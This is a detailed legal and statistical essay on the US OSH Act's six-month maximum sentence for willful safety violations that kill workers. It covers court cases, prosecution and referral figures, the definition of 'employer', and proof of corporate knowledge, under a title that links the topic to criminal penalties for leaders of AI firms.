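# The six-month maximum for willful safety violations that kill workers, and what it suggests about criminal penalties for leaders of AI firms

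## The offence: what the 1970 Act punishes and how a death becomes a case

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 is the main US federal law on workplace safety. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), an agency of the Labor Department, inspects workplaces under the Act and issues citations to employers who break its rules. The usual consequence is a civil penalty, a sum of money that an agency or court imposes without a criminal conviction. A safety violation is a crime only when an employer willfully violates a safety standard and thereby causes an employee's death. Section 666(e) of title 29 of the U.S. Code sets the maximum sentence for this crime at six months in prison, or one year if the violation came after an earlier conviction.

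Both limits make this crime, the death offence, a misdemeanour, which in federal law means a crime with a maximum sentence of one year or less. A crime with a longer maximum is a felony. Prosecutors and courts have worked within these limits for more than half a century. Their experience bears on the newer question of what criminal penalties would influence the leaders of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

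### The 1970 compromise

President Lyndon Johnson tried and failed to get a job-safety law in 1968. Judson MacLaury's *The Job Safety Law of 1970* describes the three-year struggle that ended when Richard Nixon signed the Act on 29 December 1970. One dispute was over who should write and enforce the standards. In the Congressional Record of 17 November 1970, Senator Edmund Muskie argued that the Secretary of Labor should do both, and dismissed independent boards as slow and too open to business pressure. He also complained that penalties were nowhere adequate to force industry to comply.

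A week later the House voted 220 to 173 for a substitute bill from Representatives Steiger and Sikes, according to *91st Congress > House > Vote 383* in Voteview, an archive of congressional roll calls. A conference committee reconciled the House and Senate versions, and the House adopted the result by 310 to 58 on 17 December, according to Voteview's *Key Vote 91st Congress > House > Vote 419*.

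The votes do not show why Congress chose a maximum of six months. The penalty section sets the same maximum for tipping off an employer about an inspection and for making a false statement in a safety record. On a first conviction, an employer who falsified an injury log therefore faced the same maximum prison term and $10,000 fine as one whose willful violation killed a worker. Congress seems to have applied a standard term to the Act's three crimes rather than weighed how serious it is to kill a worker, but this is an inference from the text.

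In 1970 the maximum civil penalty for a willful violation was also $10,000, whether or not anyone died. Congress raised it to $70,000 in 1990 but did not change the criminal provision. The U.S. Code lists no amendment to the death offence since 1970, and the bills to make it a felony have all failed.

### What the prosecution must prove

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Willful Violation Of A Safety Standard Which Causes Death To An Employee*, an archived entry in its manual for federal prosecutors, lists four elements of the offence. The defendant must be an employer in a business affecting commerce and must have violated a standard, rule, order or regulation under the Act. The violation must have been willful, and it must have caused an employee's death. Prosecutors must prove each element beyond a reasonable doubt.

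A case from Kansas City shows how a court applies them. On 24 July 2014 Eric Roach, a 22-year-old ironworker, fell 36 feet from the steel frame of an unfinished warehouse and died the next day. He was wearing a harness but had not clipped its lanyards to anything. His employer was DNRB, Inc., a subcontractor that traded as Fastrack Erectors. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri found the company guilty in *United States v. DNRB, Inc.* (2017).

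The court readily found the first element met, because Fastrack affected commerce by working in five other states and using equipment from outside Missouri. (The word "employer" becomes a serious obstacle when the defendant is a person and not a company.) On the second element, the regulations required fall protection for steelworkers at the height where Roach was working. Fastrack argued on appeal that Roach's harness and connectors were all the rules required. Judge Gruender (2018), in *United States v. DNRB, Inc*, answered that the regulations require employers to protect workers, and that a harness does not protect a worker unless it is attached.

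A violation is willful if the employer knew of the legal requirement or was plainly indifferent to it. The prosecution need not show that the employer wanted to hurt anyone. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, an employer's honest belief that his own method was safe is no defence, and his decision to follow his own judgement instead of the standard may be evidence against him. A company also cannot leave its supervisors ignorant of the rules and then use their ignorance as a defence. The Missouri court stated a slightly stricter test, under which the employer must know both the facts that make the work dangerous and the legal duty to make it safe.

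Fastrack failed on either version. OSHA had cited it before under one of the same regulations, and at a safety meeting before the job began, its foremen had shown they understood the rules. When Roach's partner asked the foreman, Bob Wiechens, for fall-protection equipment, Wiechens said there was none and they were not going to get any. He then watched the two men work unprotected. The law treats a supervisor's knowledge as the company's own, so prosecutors did not have to trace the decision to an executive. That rule makes it much easier to convict a company than the person who runs it.

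To establish causation, the death must have been a foreseeable result of the violation and must not have happened without it. Nobody was watching Roach when he fell, and nobody knows exactly why he did, but the court did not need to know why. With a working fall-arrest system he would have dropped no more than six feet, and a fatal fall is a foreseeable result of letting someone walk on steel at that height without one.

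### What falls outside the offence

If Roach had survived with a broken spine, his employer would have committed no crime under this provision. Collins (1990) reported in the *Los Angeles Times* that the law had no criminal penalty for serious injuries, and Congress has not added one to the provision since. Two employers can therefore take the same risk with the same knowledge, and only the one whose worker dies can face a charge. The person killed must also be an employee, so the provision does not cover a passer-by killed by a collapsing crane.

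A second gap is that the death offence does not cover breaches of the Act's "general duty" clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. OSHA can impose civil penalties for those breaches. But where it has written no standard or regulation for a hazard, an employer can ignore the hazard, knowing it is deadly, and not commit the death offence even if a worker dies from it.

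### The maximum sentence

The Act itself sets fines of up to $10,000 for a first conviction and $20,000 for a later one, but a general federal law now allows larger fines. In 1984 Congress sorted federal crimes into classes by their maximum prison terms. The death offence became a Class B misdemeanour, the class for crimes with a maximum term of more than thirty days and up to six months. Under 18 U.S.C. § 3571, a court can fine an individual up to $250,000 and an organisation up to $500,000 for a misdemeanour of this class that results in death, as OSHA's *Historical Notes* explain. The court can instead impose a fine of up to twice the gain or loss from the offence if that is more.

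Some accounts still give only the older fine limits. The National Law Review's *OSH Law Primer, Part XIII* (2025), written by a law firm, puts the maximum fine for a first offender at $10,000, but the actual limit is $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for a company. The general law left the maximum prison term at six months.

The federal sentencing guidelines do not apply to Class B misdemeanours. In most federal cases the judge begins with these guidelines, which recommend a range based on the gravity of the crime and the defendant's record. For a Class B misdemeanour, the judge weighs the general factors that Congress lists for all sentencing, including deterrence and respect for the law, and may then choose any sentence up to the maximum. As Gruender noted, an appeal court will uphold a sentence within that limit unless it is "plainly unreasonable".

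The effect on the right to a jury trial is less clear. Under the U.S. Code's *Petty offense defined* (2022), a Class B misdemeanour is "petty" only if its maximum fine is no higher than the ordinary limit for its class. The death offence has the higher limits that apply when someone dies, so on a plain reading it is not petty. But that definition governs the federal criminal code and does not settle whether the Constitution gives defendants a right to a jury. In practice, defendants have had juries. A Texas jury heard the case that Judge Garwood reviewed in *United States of America v. Bruce Shear* (1992), and Fastrack was tried by a judge alone at its own request.

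### From a death to a sentence

Suppose a small contractor is laying pipe in a nine-foot-deep trench, in soft ground that earlier crews have dug up and refilled. OSHA's standard requires the contractor to slope or brace the walls, or to use a trench box, a frame that shields the workers inside it. The company's only box is at another site. In the morning, the foreman tells the owner that one wall is cracking. The owner, who has paid a penalty for an unsupported trench before, tells him to finish by evening. That afternoon, the wall collapses and kills a pipe layer.

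An OSHA inspector comes to the site, measures the trench and interviews the crew. Her most important evidence concerns what the owner knew. If he had merely failed to notice a hazard that a diligent employer would have seen, she would call the violation "serious", which carries a civil penalty of up to $7,000. The foreman's warning and the earlier penalty support a willful citation instead, which carries $5,000 to $70,000 per violation. These are the amounts in the text of the Code, and inflation adjustments have since raised what OSHA can charge. Within the limits, the penalty depends on the size of the business, the gravity of the violation, and the employer's good faith and history of violations.

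Those factors can greatly reduce the penalty for a death. In 1972 a temporary worker named Johnny Boseman fell 30 feet through a hole in a warehouse roof. The maximum penalty for a serious violation was then $1,000, and the Labor Department reduced the penalty to $600, as Brown (1975) recounts in *Atlas Roofing Company Inc v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*.

In the trench example, the owner has 15 working days to contest the citation before the penalty becomes final. If he contests it, an administrative law judge holds a hearing, the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission may review the outcome, and a federal appeals court can review it after that. There is no jury at any stage. Boseman's employer argued that such penalties were really criminal fines and that it was entitled to the protections of a criminal trial. Brown rejected this, chiefly because Congress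 had deliberately set up separate civil and criminal sanctions and meant the civil ones to regulate employers, not to punish them.

A criminal case can follow from the same inspection, but several more people have to agree to it. According to the National Law Review, OSHA's area director recommends prosecution to the regional director, who sends the file to a Labor Department lawyer if he agrees. The lawyer decides whether the facts and the law support a case, and OSHA's head office also has a say in sensitive matters. OSHA cannot bring the charge itself, so if they decide to go ahead, the department makes a criminal referral, a request that the Justice Department consider prosecution.

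The prosecutor now has a file built largely for a civil case and must judge whether the evidence is strong enough for a criminal one. The foreman might not repeat his story under oath, and the defence might blame a leaking water main for the collapse. She must also decide whether a charge with a six-month maximum is worth time she could spend on other work. If she refuses the case, which lawyers call a declination, the civil penalty is the only sanction under the OSH Act.

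If the prosecutor goes ahead, she might file an information, a charge that doesn't require a grand jury, which is how Fastrack was charged, or seek an indictment from a grand jury. Either way, the case will probably be slow. The trench in the *Shear* case collapsed in March 1987, and the indictment came in December 1990. Fastrack's trial ended two years after Roach's fall, and the judge took another five months to issue his findings, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Missouri, in *Company Convicted of OSHA Violation That Caused Worker's Death at KC Jobsite* (2017).

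If the court convicts both the contractor's company and its owner, only the owner can go to jail, and the judge may well give him probation instead. In *Shear*, the trial judge gave the company's superintendent three years' probation, 100 hours of community service and a $5,000 fine. The appeals court later reversed his conviction because he was an employee and the offence applies to employers.

The judge fined Fastrack $500,000, the most the ordinary limits allowed. OSHA had initially proposed separate civil penalties of $21,000 for serious violations and $490,000 for willful ones, according to the law firm Littler. By the time of sentencing, the company had closed, and the presentence report concluded that it could not pay. The judge fined it anyway, "hoping they have some more corporate formalities left to pay".

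## How many deaths led to referral, prosecution and prison

Convictions like Fastrack's are rare. For the first three decades of the OSH Act, nobody could say how rare, because OSHA had never fully studied how often willful violations killed workers or what happened to the employers afterwards. David Barstow and his colleagues at the New York Times spent eight months investigating these questions and published the results in December 2003. The Pulitzer Prizes (2004) republished the articles after the newspaper won the prize for public service.

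### The New York Times count

Barstow's team tried to identify every death from 1982 to 2002 that investigators had blamed on a willful safety violation, and every prosecution, conviction, jail sentence and civil fine that followed. They ran a computer analysis of OSHA inspection data and drew on hundreds of interviews and thousands of government records.

OSHA had investigated 1,242 such cases, and in 93% of them it did not seek a prosecution. In 17 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, prosecutors brought no charges at all over willful violations that had killed 423 workers. The usual consequence was a fine. The median fine for a willful violation that killed someone was $5,800 until 1991, and $30,240 after Congress raised the civil penalties. When Barstow showed OSHA his findings, its head, John Henshaw, ordered a separate analysis, and his aides said the results closely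 matched Barstow's.

At least 70 employers escaped prosecution after a death and then willfully broke safety law again, and scores more workers died. One was Moeves Plumbing, a small Ohio company. After a trench collapse killed one of its workers, Clint Daley, in 1989, the owner, Linda Moeves, promised safety meetings and training. OSHA had been warning and citing the company over its trenches since 1984, according to EHS Today's *NY Times Articles Show Lack of Criminal Prosecutions* (2003).

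In 2002 an inspector found two Moeves employees in a 15-foot trench with a trench box that was too small. Two weeks later an unsupported trench 10 feet deep collapsed and killed Patrick Walters, who was 22. OSHA cited the company for a willful violation at each trench. The day after Walters's widow received the news, OSHA signed a settlement that removed the word "willful" from the citation for his death and cut the company's fines from $90,000 to $54,000. OSHA never referred the case to the Justice Department.

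The 70 employers are good evidence that fines and promises failed to stop some companies, but weaker evidence that prosecution would have stopped them. The Times did not report how often employers reoffended after a prosecution, and there were few prosecuted employers to study. A large company with hundreds of sites is also more likely than a small one to appear in the records twice, regardless of how it treats safety.

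### OSHA's own figures for the same years

Two months later, OSHA gave its own figures to the trade magazine EHS Today, which published them in *Justice Dept. Drops Most Criminal OSHA Referrals* (2004). Over the same two decades, OSHA had referred 119 of the fatal cases to the Justice Department. Prosecutors declined 68 of them (57%), partly because the offence is only a misdemeanour, and pursued the other 51.

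About 32 of those 51 cases (63%) ended in pretrial settlements with no prison time for the defendant. Prosecutors won convictions at trial in four, the most recent about seven years earlier. At least one defendant went to prison in nine cases, which is fewer than one for every hundred deaths, or groups of deaths, that OSHA had blamed on a willful violation.

These numbers do not quite fit the Times's. If OSHA sought no prosecution in 93% of 1,242 cases, it sought one in about 87, but 119 referrals would be nearly 10% of the cases. The gap has no obvious explanation. ISHN, another trade magazine, reported that 3.9% of cases were referred, or about 48. That is close to the 51 cases that prosecutors pursued, so the magazine may have confused prosecutions with referrals. By any of these figures, at least nine in ten cases never reached prosecutors.

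The count of 2,197 deaths comes from 1,798 investigations, of which OSHA carried out 1,242. The other 556 belonged to 21 states and one territory that run their own workplace safety programmes in place of the federal one. EHS Today wrongly attributed all 2,197 deaths to OSHA's 1,242 cases, and other accounts have mixed up the two numbers in other ways.

The same mix-up has affected the jail figures. ISHN's *AFL-CIO takes aim at OSHA* reports that the AFL-CIO, the main federation of US labour unions, compared 16 convictions with jail time to OSHA's 1,242 cases. But the Times's 16 jail sentences included state prosecutions, and OSHA counted nine federal cases with prison time.

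| 1982–2002 | Federal and state cases (the Times) | Federal cases only (EHS Today, from OSHA) |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations that found a willful violation behind a death | 1,798 | 1,242 (the Times's count) |
| Referred to prosecutors | 196 | 119 |
| Pursued by prosecutors | not given | 51 |
| Convictions | 81 | 4 at trial; total not given |
| Jail or prison | 16 sentences | 9 cases |

For the 2,197 deaths, courts imposed less than 30 years of jail in total. Twenty of those years came from a single case, a 1991 fire at a North Carolina chicken plant that killed 25 workers, which leaves less than ten years for the other 2,172 deaths. The 20-year sentence could not have come from the offence of willfully causing a worker's death, because even 25 consecutive six-month terms would total twelve and a half years.

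California prosecuted more employers for safety violations than all the other state-run programmes put together, so the combined figures make the typical state look more active than it was.

### The total since 1970

For totals over a longer period, most writers rely on a running count in the AFL-CIO's annual report on workplace deaths. Up to 2013, federal prosecutors had brought 88 cases under the Act, and the defendants had served a combined 100 months in jail, according to a manual for prosecutors from the Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favours stronger regulation. That averages a little over one month per case. Safety News Alert's *Record number of criminal prosecutions for worker deaths* repeated both totals from the AFL-CIO's report on fiscal 2014. By April 2022, prosecutors had brought 115 cases, according to the AFL-CIO's *Death on the Job* (2022).

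The pace of prosecution has hardly changed. From 1982 to 2002 the Justice Department pursued two or three cases a year. A speaker at a U.S. Senate hearing in 2007 or 2008 (*Senate Hearing 110-895*) counted ten prosecutions in the previous five years, or two a year. The increase from 88 to 115 is about three a year. *OSHA Steps Up Prosecution of Safety Violations*, published by EHS Today in October 2022, gave two examples, both recent cases in which prosecutors had charged only OSH Act crimes after a death.

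In fiscal 2014 the Labor Department "referred or assisted with" 27 criminal cases over workers' deaths, the most in its history. That figure cannot be compared directly with the 119 referrals of the earlier period, which averaged about six a year. It can include cases the department assisted with but did not refer, such as a local prosecutor's manslaughter case, which would not count as a prosecution under the Act.

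Campaigners often compare these totals with all deaths at work. The Senate speaker compared his ten prosecutions with 10,000 deaths that OSHA had investigated, and Safety News Alert compared the 88 with more than 390,000 workplace deaths since 1970. Most of those deaths could not have led to this charge, because some employers broke no rule, others broke one without knowing it, and many of the dead worked in states with their own programmes. The 1,242 willful cases are a much fairer base for comparison, and only about 4% of them were prosecuted.

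The running total also leaves out employers charged after a worker's death under other laws, such as environmental statutes and state homicide laws. It therefore shows how often prosecutors use the death offence, but understates how many employers faced any criminal charge.

### Zero referrals and two prosecutions

The AFL-CIO said in its 2026 report that the second Trump administration had "issued zero criminal referrals" for violations of the OSH Act. Common Dreams' *'Death on the Job' Report Details Workplace Safety Decline Under Trump* (2026) listed this among the federation's complaints about weaker enforcement. Yet by August 2026 TRAC, a Syracuse University data centre that compiles federal enforcement records, showed two prosecutions in fiscal 2026 under section 666, the Act's penalty section.

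Both counts can be true, because they may cover entirely separate periods. The federation published its report on 27 April 2026 using enforcement data from fiscal 2025, according to Safety+Health's *AFL-CIO and OSHA Commemorate Workers Memorial Day* (2026). That fiscal year ended on 30 September 2025, and the two prosecutions TRAC counted came after that date.

Referral and prosecution are separate steps, and a case can take years to reach court, as *Shear* did. Charges filed in early 2026 could easily have come from a referral by the Biden administration. Section 666 also doesn't require a referral before a prosecutor can bring a charge.

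The two prosecutions may not concern deaths, because TRAC's total also includes the section's other two crimes, tipping off an employer about an inspection and falsifying a safety record.

The claim of zero referrals is hard to check independently. OSHA's table of enforcement activity has no row for criminal referrals to the Justice Department. Its "referrals" row, which shows 6,079 for fiscal 2025, counts inspections that began when someone referred a hazard to OSHA. The AFL-CIO also openly opposes the administration's labour policy, although the Labor Department could easily disprove a false claim of zero by naming a single case.

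If OSHA made no referrals between the inauguration in January 2025 and the end of that September, as claimed, chance alone probably doesn't explain it. At the 1982 to 2002 average of about six a year, OSHA would have made around four in that time. If referrals arrived independently at that rate, a stretch that long without any would occur about one time in fifty. This comparison is rough because the rate may have changed between 2002 and 2025.

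OSHA opened 909 inspections after deaths or catastrophes in fiscal 2025, up from 863 the year before, while its total inspections fell from 34,625 to 30,273. The death offence requires a willful violation, and OSHA found fewer of these. A group of Democratic senators calculated from OSHA's statistics that it made 42% fewer willful findings from April to September 2025 than in the same months of 2024, as the law firm Jones Walker reported in *Fewer OSHA Inspections Causing Alarm*.

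A shortage of inspectors is one likely reason. OSHA lost more than 180 inspectors in the year to September 2025, and its head, David Keeling, told the senators he aimed to fill 180 vacancies. Willful cases take far more investigation than ordinary ones, so a short-staffed agency might bring fewer of them even if its policy on prosecution stayed the same.

### The 2025 executive order

On 9 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14294, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, which made criminal enforcement of regulatory offences "disfavored" across the government (Federal Register, 2025). The order gave each agency a year to list every regulation it enforces that carries a criminal penalty, and strongly discouraged prosecuting breaches of any regulation not on the list.

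The order almost certainly covers the death offence, because it applies to federal regulations enforceable by a criminal penalty, and OSHA's standards carry one when a willful breach kills an employee. But it is aimed mainly at strict liability, which requires no proof of intent, knowledge or negligence. Under the order, prosecution is most appropriate for people who know, or can be presumed to know, what a regulation requires and who willingly disobey it, causing or risking substantial public harm. An employer who knowingly breaks a safety standard and kills someone fits that description well.

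The order asks prosecutors to focus on defendants who allegedly knew that their conduct was unlawful, so it fits cases of plain indifference less well. An official who did not want to refer a case like Walters's could use that focus as a reason.

The order also required agencies to publish their criteria for criminal referrals, which had to include four factors: the harm, the defendant's potential gain, his specialised knowledge, and evidence that he knew he was breaking the law. The law firm Husch Blackwell noted in *Trump Administration Clarifies Criminal Enforcement Priorities* that several agencies did little more than repeat these. The Department of Labor's *Guidance on Referrals for Potential Criminal Enforcement*, published on 25 June 2025, has four more. The first factor on its list is whether an employee died or was seriously injured, and the second is whether the conduct was particularly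 egregious, for example because the employer had a history of similar violations.

The department's written criteria thus gave deaths priority, but its criteria have never been a good guide to how many cases it refers. The new wording is nearly the same as that of a directive its top lawyer circulated in 2003, which asked for special consideration of cases in which the employer's conduct was particularly egregious, such as those with a history of similar violations. The Times had found that OSHA seldom referred even repeat offenders.

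According to Seyfarth's *Supervisors Be Warned*, a law firm's advice to employers, the agencies used to review every death with an alleged willful violation for possible criminal enforcement. The 2025 guidance lists factors for officials to weigh when deciding on a referral, but does not commit them to reviewing every such death.

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with ties to the labour movement, objected in *President Trump signs executive order to minimize criminal penalties for violating regulations* that agencies already kept criminal charges for serious cases, such as employers who falsify records to hide violations that lead to deaths. It expected the order to discourage even those charges. The absence of referrals is consistent with that prediction, but it began in January, almost four months before the order, and OSHA was losing inspectors at the same time, so the counts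 are not enough to separate the order's effect from other causes.

### How many of the deaths were provable crimes

None of these figures show how many of the deaths prosecutors could have proved were crimes. Henshaw told the Times that OSHA referred so few cases because most lacked the evidence for a criminal conviction, which requires more evidence than a civil citation.

His aides also pointed out that 151 of the cases involved only the general duty clause, which the death offence does not cover. Excluding those leaves 1,091 cases that OSHA could legally have referred. It referred 119, or about 11%. Henshaw's explanation accounts for the rest only if nearly nine in ten of OSHA's willful findings in these cases were too weak to refer to a prosecutor.

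That seems unlikely, because OSHA uses the label "willful" sparingly. In fiscal 2003 it classed only 404 of 83,539 violations that way, and it sometimes spent thousands of hours gathering evidence before doing so. "We make sure we have the evidence," said John Miles, who ran its operations in five southern states.

Judges had also agreed with OSHA's inspectors in some of the unreferred cases. In 1998 a front-end loader crushed a worker to death in Beaver Falls, Pennsylvania. Inspectors concluded that his employer, Venango Environmental, had long known the machine's brakes and steering were defective. An administrative law judge found the case "replete with evidence" of willful violations, but OSHA did not refer it.

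Prosecutors declined more than half of the cases OSHA sent them, and those were presumably among its strongest. They must have declined some because the evidence was weak and others because they were reluctant to spend time on a misdemeanour, but OSHA's figures do not show how many fall into each group. It would therefore be a mistake to treat all 1,091 cases as unpunished crimes.

The total could also be higher than 1,091. Between 1990 and the Times investigation, OSHA changed 202 fatal cases from "willful" to "unclassified", a category that is not in the Act, usually in exchange for a settlement. A count of only final citations would miss those cases, as well as deaths for which OSHA agreed not to allege a willful violation at all.

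One such death took place at the Motiva refinery in Delaware City in 2001. Managers ordered work near a tank of spent sulphuric acid although employees had warned them that the tank was badly corroded. A welding torch ignited leaking vapour, and the explosion threw Jeffrey Davis, aged 50, into the acid. OSHA settled with the company and made no criminal referral. When Delaware's attorney general, M. Jane Brady, announced that she would seek charges, one of Motiva's lawyers replied, "You got to be kidding me." Brady charged the company under state law, and in 2003 it pleaded no contest to criminally negligent homicide. That crime is easier to prove than a willful violation, so the plea does not show whether federal prosecutors could have won a case.

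## Why so few cases are brought

Few cases are brought partly because OSHA never asked prosecutors to consider most of the deaths it blamed on willful violations. Critics usually blame the six-month maximum, and a longer one might persuade a prosecutor to take a case she already has. But it would not make a site manager an "employer", the only kind of defendant the death offence covers, or supply evidence that an inspector failed to collect.

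### What a misdemeanour is worth to a prosecutor

The Justice Department itself has complained about the maximum. John Cruden supervised the department's Environmental Crimes Section, which also handled cases of dead and injured workers. In *Possible Modifications to the Criminal Penalty Provisions* (Cruden, 2010), he told a House subcommittee that the offence, a misdemeanour, gives prosecutors "little incentive", because they must save their limited resources for the crimes that Congress has marked as the most serious by making them felonies. By his account, the short maximum sentence also discourages them.

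*Prosecuting Worker Endangerment* (Uhlmann 2008) describes the same choice in the US Attorneys' offices, the local offices that bring most federal prosecutions. They handle drug and gun crimes as well as a wide range of regulatory laws. Uhlmann wrote that most of them concentrate on felonies and do not spend time on regulatory misdemeanours.

David Uhlmann ran the Environmental Crimes Section from 2000 to 2007, so his account and Cruden's are largely not independent. Cruden's sentence about incentives repeats Uhlmann's almost word for word, and both men were arguing for heavier penalties. Uhlmann's footnote to his claim about the local offices gives the number of prosecutions since 1970 (68 by 2008), which doesn't show why the offices turned cases down. Still, both men had spent years overseeing decisions about which cases to bring, so they were well placed to know how prosecutors choose.

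The section's record fits their account. In 2005 it began an initiative against employers who endangered workers while breaking environmental laws. By March 2010 it had charged the death offence in only two of the initiative's cases. In the others, its lawyers charged violations of environmental laws or general crimes such as lying to investigators, all with much longer maximum sentences.

Howard Mavity, a lawyer who defends employers, noted in Fisher Phillips' *Is OSHA Going to Put You in Jail?* (2015) that most federal prosecutions involve employers who lied to OSHA or fabricated evidence. PBS reports that after Jeffrey Highfill fell more than 25 feet from a roof in Mason, Ohio, his employer, LeMaster Steel Erectors, pleaded guilty to a willful violation. Its safety director, a regional manager and a foreman pleaded guilty to making false statements to OSHA's investigators. Fisher Phillips'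 *Federal Appeals Court Upholds Criminal Convictions After OSHA Inspection* reports that, after five deaths at a Wisconsin mill, an employee who admitted submitting false records received 24 months in prison. That is four times the maximum for a first conviction under the death offence.

False-statement charges also appeal to prosecutors because anyone can commit the crime. They could charge all three LeMaster men with lying, but probably could not have charged any of them with a willful safety violation that killed a worker.

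### Who counts as an employer

The Act defines an employer as a person engaged in a business affecting commerce "who has employees", and a "person" can be an individual or a corporation. If a corporation employs the worker who died, it usually employs his boss too. The Act does not say whether a manager has employees himself or only manages the corporation's, a question that Deborah Harris, who headed the Environmental Crimes Section by 2020, raised in *Protecting America's Workers* (Department of Justice Journal of Federal Law and Practice, 2020). The courts worked out an answer in three cases in the early 1990s.

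Patrick Doig was managing the construction of a tunnel for Milwaukee's sewer authority when an explosion there killed three workers in November 1988. Prosecutors charged his employer, the S.A. Healy Company, with willful safety violations that caused the deaths, and charged Doig with aiding and abetting the violations. Under a general federal law, someone who helps to commit a crime is as guilty as the main offender. A jury convicted Healy on every count, but the trial judge dismissed the charges against Doig, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal in *United States v. Doig* (1991).

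The appeals judges relied partly on the wording of the penalty section. For its other two crimes, tipping off an employer and falsifying a record, the section uses the broad terms "any person" and "whoever", so the judges presumed that Congress had chosen the narrower word "employer" on purpose. They also thought it illogical to say that Doig had aided Healy, because Healy was guilty as a result of what Doig himself had done, and he would have been aiding himself.

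The Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Shear* (1992) reached the same result for Bruce Shear, the superintendent in charge of the Texas trench. Shear could make decisions on site that bound the company, but he was not an officer, director or shareholder. The judges reasoned that employees carry out nearly all violations, so Congress must have considered making them criminally liable and decided against it. They refused to let prosecutors bring employees in "through the back door". The company's president had final authority over it and owned about 60% of its shares, but prosecutors had not charged him.

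An owner who runs the work himself, however, may count as the employer. John Cusack was the president and only officer of Quality Steel, which he ran from his home. According to prosecutors, he hired and paid the workers, bid for jobs, wrote himself cheques from the company's account and directed the building of the warehouse frame where Hugo Castro died in 1989. In *United States v. Cusack* (1992), Judge Debevoise of the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey refused to dismiss the charge. He held that an officer's role, particularly in a small company, can be so "pervasive and total" that the officer is in effect the company and therefore the employer.

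It is uncertain whether executives of larger companies count as employers. The judges in *Doig* said that an officer or director would "arguably" be an employer, but Doig was neither, so the remark does not bind later courts. Debevoise's test would exclude most executives of a large company, because no one person there does everything that Cusack did.

It is also unclear whether prosecutors can charge an officer with aiding the offence. The U.S. Department of Justice manual says they cannot and cites *Doig*, but a footnote in that opinion says they might be able to "in the appropriate circumstance". Debevoise thought the question would seldom matter, because prosecutors can charge an officer with the offence itself if he counts as an employer and cannot charge him with aiding it if he does not.

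The government warned in *Doig* that only sole proprietors and partners would still risk jail. The judges replied that prosecutions were rare anyway, that officers could still go to jail, and that Congress could change the law's wording.

In 2004 an unnamed Justice Department official told EHS Today that prosecutors can usually pursue only small companies whose owners also supervise the work. In a large company, the official said, the supervisor who breaks the rule is not the employer. The owner is, but he usually knows nothing about the violation, so proving that he acted willfully is almost impossible. The official concluded that making the offence a felony might not lead to many more prosecutions unless Congress also allowed prosecutors to charge the supervisor.

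The official exaggerated how easily large companies escape, because prosecutors can charge the corporation itself. They charged Healy and L.E. Myers, one of the largest electrical contractors in the country. The word "employer" benefits the people inside large companies rather than the companies themselves. When the corporation is the only possible defendant, a prosecutor gains nothing from a longer prison term, because a corporation cannot go to jail. This weakens the case for blaming the six-month maximum for how few cases are brought.

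The word can also protect a parent company. In *United States v. Myr Group, Inc* (2004), the government tried to hold a parent company criminally liable over workers its subsidiary employed. The Seventh Circuit objected that, on the government's theory, a firm that sold a coffee shop a defective espresso machine would be liable under the Act if the machine exploded and scalded a waiter. The court treated the case as different from an earlier one, which held that a contractor can commit the offence if its violation kills another contractor's worker on the same construction site.

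### Proving what a company knew

A prosecutor who charges only the corporation still has to show that it acted willfully. At the Ladish Malting Company, a worker fell to his death when a fire escape platform collapsed. The trial judge told the jury that the company knew of the danger if it "should have known" about it. The jury convicted, and the judge fined the company $450,000.

In *United States v. Ladish Malting Co.* (1998), the Seventh Circuit ordered a new trial. Judge Easterbrook wrote that knowledge in a criminal statute means actual knowledge. If "willful" also covered employers who merely should have known of a hazard, it would mean the same as "serious", the Act's lesser category.

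Easterbrook rejected Ladish's other arguments. He held that a good safety programme is no defence for an employer who knows about a deadly hazard and ignores it. Ladish also wanted the jury to consider that a company, like a person, can forget. Easterbrook answered that a company with a memo on file about an unsound platform still knows of the danger after everyone who read the memo has left. What ordinary workers know can also count as the company's knowledge if it has made them responsible for inspecting or reporting hazards.

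That last condition decided a later case. In December 1999 a foreman at L.E. Myers sent Blake Lane, an apprentice, across a transmission tower near Chicago to check a "static" wire. These wires are normally dead, but the utility that owned the tower had electrified this one to power warning lights for aircraft. Lane touched it by accident, and the shock killed him. Myers employees testified that they had never heard of an electrified static wire.

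Prosecutors argued that the company knew such wires existed because a Myers crew had repaired one in October 1970. The trial judge told the jury that anything employees learned on the job about their work counted as the company's knowledge. The jury convicted the company, and the judge sentenced it to three years' probation and a $500,000 fine.

In *United States v. L.E. Myers Company* (2009), the Seventh Circuit reversed the company's conviction. It held that a company knows about a hazard only if the employee who learned of it had a duty to report or fix it. The trial judge had also given an "ostrich" instruction, which let the jury infer knowledge if the company had shut its eyes to the truth. The Seventh Circuit said this instruction requires evidence that someone took deliberate steps to avoid finding out, and that a lack of curiosity is not enough. The reversal left prosecutors facing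 a second trial over a misdemeanour more than nine years after Lane's death.

The same jury had acquitted the company over another death. In March 2000 an electric shock killed Wade Cumpston, an experienced lineman, while he was replacing insulators. A crew member testified that the men had complained their grounding cables were too short. The foreman had told them to use the cables or go home.

This looks like better evidence of knowledge than a 29-year-old repair. But other witnesses contradicted it, and an expert for the company said the cables were the right length. Nobody could describe the accident, because the only survivor had lost his memory of it.

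The verdict does not show what the jurors doubted, but gaps like these also make causation harder to prove. OSHA does not have to prove causation to issue a willful citation, because an employer can commit a willful violation without hurting anyone.

These reversals show that the test for knowledge is demanding, but prosecutors can meet it. In both cases the trial judge had given the jury the wrong test, and Easterbrook said a properly instructed jury could have convicted Ladish on the evidence. Fastrack's trial judge applied a test much like the correct one and found the company guilty.

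The test also requires some knowledge of the law. Uhlmann objected that this may make ignorance of the law a defence, which criminal law usually does not allow. He had some reason to worry, because Easterbrook repeated an earlier ruling that a violation is not willful if the employer relied on a "nonfrivolous" reading of the regulation. In EHS Today's *OSHA Will Train Inspectors To Do Criminal Investigations* (2004), a Justice Department official said that OSHA's standards often lack the precision that a criminal case needs. A vague standard makes it easier for an employer to claim that he read it differently.

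### Inspectors trained for civil cases

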